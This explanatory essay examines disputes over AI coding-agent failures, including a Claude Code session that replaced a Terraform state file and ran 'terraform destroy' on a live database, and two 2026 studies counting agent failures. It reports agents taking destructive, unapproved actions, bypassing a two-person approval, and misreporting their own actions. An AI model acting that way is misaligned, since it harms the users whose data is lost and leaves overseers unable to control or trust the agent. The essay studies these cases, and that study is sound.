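Sometimes the agent didn't do what the principal blames it for. In *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, Zhang recounts how a developer publicly accused Claude Code of wiping out unsaved changes to a project about every ten minutes. The accusation attracted a lot of attention, and people looked for the fault in Claude Code. The developer later found that the cause was a separate tool they had built and left running in the same folder. It restored the files to an earlier version each time it checked for updates.

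The accusation was plausible. Zhang mentions another report in which Claude ran the same kind of reset without authorization, after assuring the user that it was safe. But when files disappear and no tool call in the agent's log explains it, it's worth checking what else could have removed them, such as a backup program or a colleague on a shared drive.

### Two accounts of a deleted database

On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site offering free technical courses. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site, has given at least two accounts of the incident, and they differ on points that bear on whether the agent had the authority to do this.

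Grigorev gives the longer account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to work out which items were new.

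While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder so the agent could compare the two sets. He didn't notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, so that the state file now described the live site. The agent then ran "terraform destroy", which deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

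Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is an undated interview in which Grigorev tells the story again.

| Point | Grigorev's post | Rootly interview |
|---|---|---|
| What he asked for before the cleanup | To identify which items were new and which belonged to the live site | To leave the live site alone, delete only the new items, and "show me the list first" |
| How the agent raised the command | "I will do a terraform destroy" | "how about I just run terraform destroy?" |
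| How he responded | He didn't stop it | He thought it made sense: "Let's nuke it." |

In the post, the agent announces what it is about to do and Grigorev lets it happen. In the interview, the agent makes a suggestion and he agrees, although he later says in the same interview that he saw the command and didn't stop it. The request for a list appears only in the interview.

The post is probably the better guide to the wording, because Grigorev published it within about two weeks. But he may have asked for a list and not thought it worth mentioning. Or he may remember asking for one because he now reviews every Terraform plan himself, much as people who change a medical preference often believe they held the new one all along. The session log could settle this, but neither account includes it.

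Grigorev blames himself in both accounts, with some justification. In both, the agent had advised him to keep the new project separate, and he overruled it to save a little money. This is good evidence in the agent's favor, since Grigorev has no reason to invent advice that he was wrong to ignore.

But even if Grigorev agreed to the command, he probably didn't authorize what it did. He wanted to remove duplicates, and he had supplied the old state file for comparison, not as a list of things to delete. The agent was the one that had replaced the state file, so it had reason to know that "destroy" would now reach the live site, while Grigorev had no such reason.

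Other people's accounts leave most of this out. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop and quotes Grigorev's admission that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". The article doesn't mention the announcement of the command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* states that a destroy command "was allowed to run", without identifying who allowed it or how. A researcher with only these two sources couldn't tell whether the agent had asked for permission.

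### What two counts of failures cover

Two studies from 2026 collected reports of agent failures on a large scale. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what the user expected. The researchers sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories. The most common was continuing to run without making progress, with 1,017 instances. The table gives the categories closest to a dispute over instructions.

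| What the user reported | Instances | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected or approved plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| It misreported its own actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| It acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

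The share of posts that described a failure, 2.7%, doesn't measure how often agents fail, because a post isn't a task and many posts are about something else. More than half of the posts came from two communities, one for users of Claude and one for people who run models on their own computers. People also tend to post about experiences that are unusual or infuriating. The researchers wanted to find as many kinds of failure as possible, and they don't use the counts to estimate how common each kind is.

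On 95 posts that people had also labeled, the model's labels were right 95% of the time on average across categories, but it found only 66% of the failures that the people found. The full set of posts therefore probably contains more failures than the model found.

Reports about agents failing to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of all complaints over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share could also have fallen because people complained more about other things, and complaints about wasted time and money did increase.

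For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Xiao and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, incidents tagged as "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that didn't involve a real agent, a real failure or an interaction with people, which left 695 incidents.

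They checked 280 of the records the search hadn't picked up and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 required a new category of failure, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of categories.

They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred both when users were involved at each step and when the agent worked largely alone. They define agents broadly, and one of their opening examples, the Bing chatbot that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him, has little to do with anyone's instructions.

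How an incident appears in a count like this can also depend on whose account the researchers accept. In another of their examples, they say Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a two-person approval and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. Amazon has called what appears to be the same outage a "user error", according to Nolan. Nolan also cites a CNBC report about a different series of Amazon outages. According to that report, an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

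### Why complaints can't show how often principals misremember

A complaint is usually a person's memory of what happened, with no log attached. One of the posts that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase reads, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The model that labeled this post did not have the plan to compare it with, so it would have counted the post as a departure from the plan even if the user had misremembered the plan.

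The number of complaints shows little about how often agents break instructions or how often principals misremember them. Suppose that people give agents 10,000 tasks. In 500 of them the agent breaks an instruction, and in another 100 the principal falsely remembers that it did. If one in ten of these principals posts a complaint, there will be 60 complaints, of which 10 are mistaken. If agents instead break an instruction in 100 tasks and principals misremember in 500, there will again be 60 complaints, but 50 of them will be mistaken. Someone who reads only the complaints can't tell these situations apart, although false memories are five times as common in the second.

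In reality, mistaken principals may be less likely to post, because some will open the log, find that they were wrong and say nothing. If four in five stayed silent in the second situation, only 20 complaints would remain, and principals' memories would look more reliable than in the first situation even though they were much less reliable. Rowe and the developer with the faulty tool are unusual because they published their own mistakes.

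Incident databases have a similar problem. Wang, Xiao and colleagues excluded records in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That makes sense for a study of failures, but it would also remove a case in which the agent did exactly what the principal asked and the principal forgot the instruction.

People remember these failures poorly, so asking them directly doesn't solve the problem. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Their answers fell into 14 of the study's 23 categories. Each participant then read short descriptions of five categories, with an example of each, and said whether they had experienced them. At least one person reported experiencing each category. The clearest example is excessive flattery or apology. Nobody had mentioned it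 unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it.

The researchers conclude that people had experienced these failures and needed a reminder, which is probably true of most of them. But a realistic example can also make something that never happened feel familiar, as happened with sentences and words in memory experiments. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and nobody checked their answers against a log.

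To find out how often principals misremember, researchers would have to pick finished tasks at random, including ones nobody complained about. They would ask each principal to write down the instructions from memory, and only then compare the answer with the log. Reddit posts rarely come with a log, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues note that the exchange between the person and the agent is among the least consistently recorded parts of an incident report.
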